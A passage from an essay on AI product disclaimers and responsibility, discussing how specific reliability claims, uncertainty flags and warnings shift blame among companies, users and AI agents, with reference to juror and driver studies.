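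The rewritten claim also gives observers better grounds for assigning blame. If the agent deletes a volume without stopping, the company has broken a specific promise. If the named person confirms that a copy exists without checking, that person had both a duty and a realistic chance to prevent the loss. If the customer turns the safeguard off, the customer chose the risk. People may still blame the agent in all three cases, but they will have to guess less about who could have prevented the loss.

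Specific claims put the company that makes them at a disadvantage. Listing six destroyed databases in 2,000 jobs on a sales page would alarm customers, and a competitor that says only "97% reliable" will look better. The preference for competent-sounding chatbots in the study by Khadpe and colleagues suggests that some customers would choose the competitor. Large buyers, insurers or regulators could reduce this problem by asking every seller for the same figures on the same kinds of jobs.

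### When a disclaimer only moves the blame

A serious objection to disclaimers is that a company can tell users to check everything, change nothing about its product, and leave the users to take the blame for errors they miss. Lima and colleagues raise a similar concern about explanations, which people in power could use to shift responsibility away from themselves.

The malpractice studies make this worry more credible. Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had flagged the bleed, because the radiologist had the information and didn't use it. A chatbot warning also gives the user information, so if observers reason the same way, a user who ignored the warning will look worse than one who was never warned. Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, but they learned it after the mistake, and the radiologist isn't known to have learned it at all. If a radiologist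 had known before reading the scan that the AI missed one bleed in ten, jurors could have treated that figure as evidence of carelessness.

Observers may also ignore whether checking was practical, as they did with the distracted drivers in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues. The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is more accurate than the old one and makes clear that the driver has to watch the road, but staying alert for an hour while the car drives is no easier.

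A warning's usefulness depends on what the reader can do with it. Suppose an assistant gives an office worker 50 answers a day, two of them wrong, and each takes five minutes to check. A worker told to verify everything would spend more than four hours a day checking. Almost nobody will do this, and the company knows it. If the assistant instead marks the five answers it is least sure of, and these usually include both mistakes, the worker can check them in 25 minutes. Marking them also puts some responsibility on the worker, but it prevents most of the harm, and it is fair to blame a worker who doesn't check them.

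The second kind of warning can still fail if the assistant often marks correct answers instead of mistaken ones. Workers will then check the marked answers, trust the rest and be less careful than before. A company therefore has to keep testing whether its warnings mark the real mistakes, and it can't pass that obligation to the user.

On balance, the objection is right about general disclaimers and much weaker against specific ones. General disclaimers are so common and easy to ignore that they mostly show that the company wants someone else to blame. Specific ones can prevent harm if people have the time and authority to act on them. But even a specific disclaimer doesn't make it acceptable to sell an agent for a job it often fails at, just as a sign saying "brakes sometimes fail" doesn't make it acceptable to sell the car.

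A company can test its disclaimer at little cost by showing it to a randomly chosen half of its users and counting how many of the AI's mistakes each half catches before they cause damage. If both halves catch the same number, the warning has not made users safer, and the company should improve the product or limit what the AI is allowed to do.
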